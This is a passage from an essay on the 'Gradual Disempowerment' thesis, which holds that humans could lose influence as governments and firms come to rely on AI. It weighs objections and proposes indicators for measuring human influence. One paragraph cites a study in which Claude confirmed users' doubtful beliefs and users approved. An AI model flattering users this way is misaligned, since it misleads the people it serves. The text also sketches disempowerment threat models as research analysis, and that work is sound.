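In the discussion that followed, the researchers behind the paper replied that legally owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Property rights depend on the state enforcing them, and someone who can't earn a wage has nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing them. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has no real say over tax levels or spending. They expect a government's AI to serve the government as an institution rather than the individuals who nominally lead it.

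The example of the king can also support the critics. People noticed English kings losing power. Parliament's side fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. If ruling groups usually fight to keep their power, a quiet loss of control by everyone looks less likely. But ordinary people may have much less to fight with once governments no longer need their labour.

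Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that disempowerment is possible even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes reasonably well. Davidson worries much less about such a world, but he finds one route more convincing than he had expected, in which companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AI and customers come to prefer products that play down the danger. The conversation study provides a little evidence that customers might do this, since users tended to approve of conversations in which Claude confirmed doubtful beliefs.

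Another objection is that losing influence might not be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that aristocrats lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. Davidson similarly thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If so, an indicator of human influence could fall while life got better. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people. Applying the comparison to humanity as a whole assumes that whatever replaces human control will be at least as good, which we can't determine by measuring influence.

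### What to do when feedback is weak

Davidson mostly advises waiting. Unlike a sudden seizure of power, which may leave no time to respond, a gradual loss gives people years to understand the problem and better AI to help them solve it. This is a good reason not to adopt drastic remedies now. A ban on AI in whole professions, for example, would certainly have large drawbacks, and nobody could tell whether it was working.

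The slow pace of gradual disempowerment is a weaker reason for postponing research. People need influence to reverse a loss of influence, so the problem may become visible only after they have lost too much to correct it. Slow problems also tend to get less attention than urgent ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments keep rushing to rescue collapsing industries while people's role in the economy shrinks. The scenario is not evidence, but governments do often put emergencies first.

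Researchers can study many historical cases, whereas the future they want to predict will happen only once. To test the claim about why governments respect votes, they could check whether states that came to rely on oil revenue became less responsive to their citizens, and whether the effect was smaller where courts or elections were already strong. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries. Economists can model the extreme case in which nobody's labour is needed, but their results depend on what they assume about ownership and taxes. Both sides can also cite the same history to support their views, as the argument over kings shows.

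A modest budget seems best spent on indicators first, provided that researchers check them against history. A measure of responsiveness that missed a known coup or the introduction of universal suffrage would not deserve much trust for AI. Researchers could also make some limited comparisons in the present. If a country's planning offices adopt AI in different years, researchers could measure how often public comments change a decision before and after each adoption, much as economists did with petrol stations and pricing software. This would miss effects that spread through the whole country, but it would provide a comparison group for at least one part of the argument.

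The indicators are worth collecting even if they show no clear danger, because nobody can go back later and collect a baseline. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI, and the latest figure is 25%. In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover more kinds of use, so the new answers are hard to compare with the old ones. The Bureau could also ask which decisions a business lets AI make without a person's approval, and keep the wording the same for ten years.
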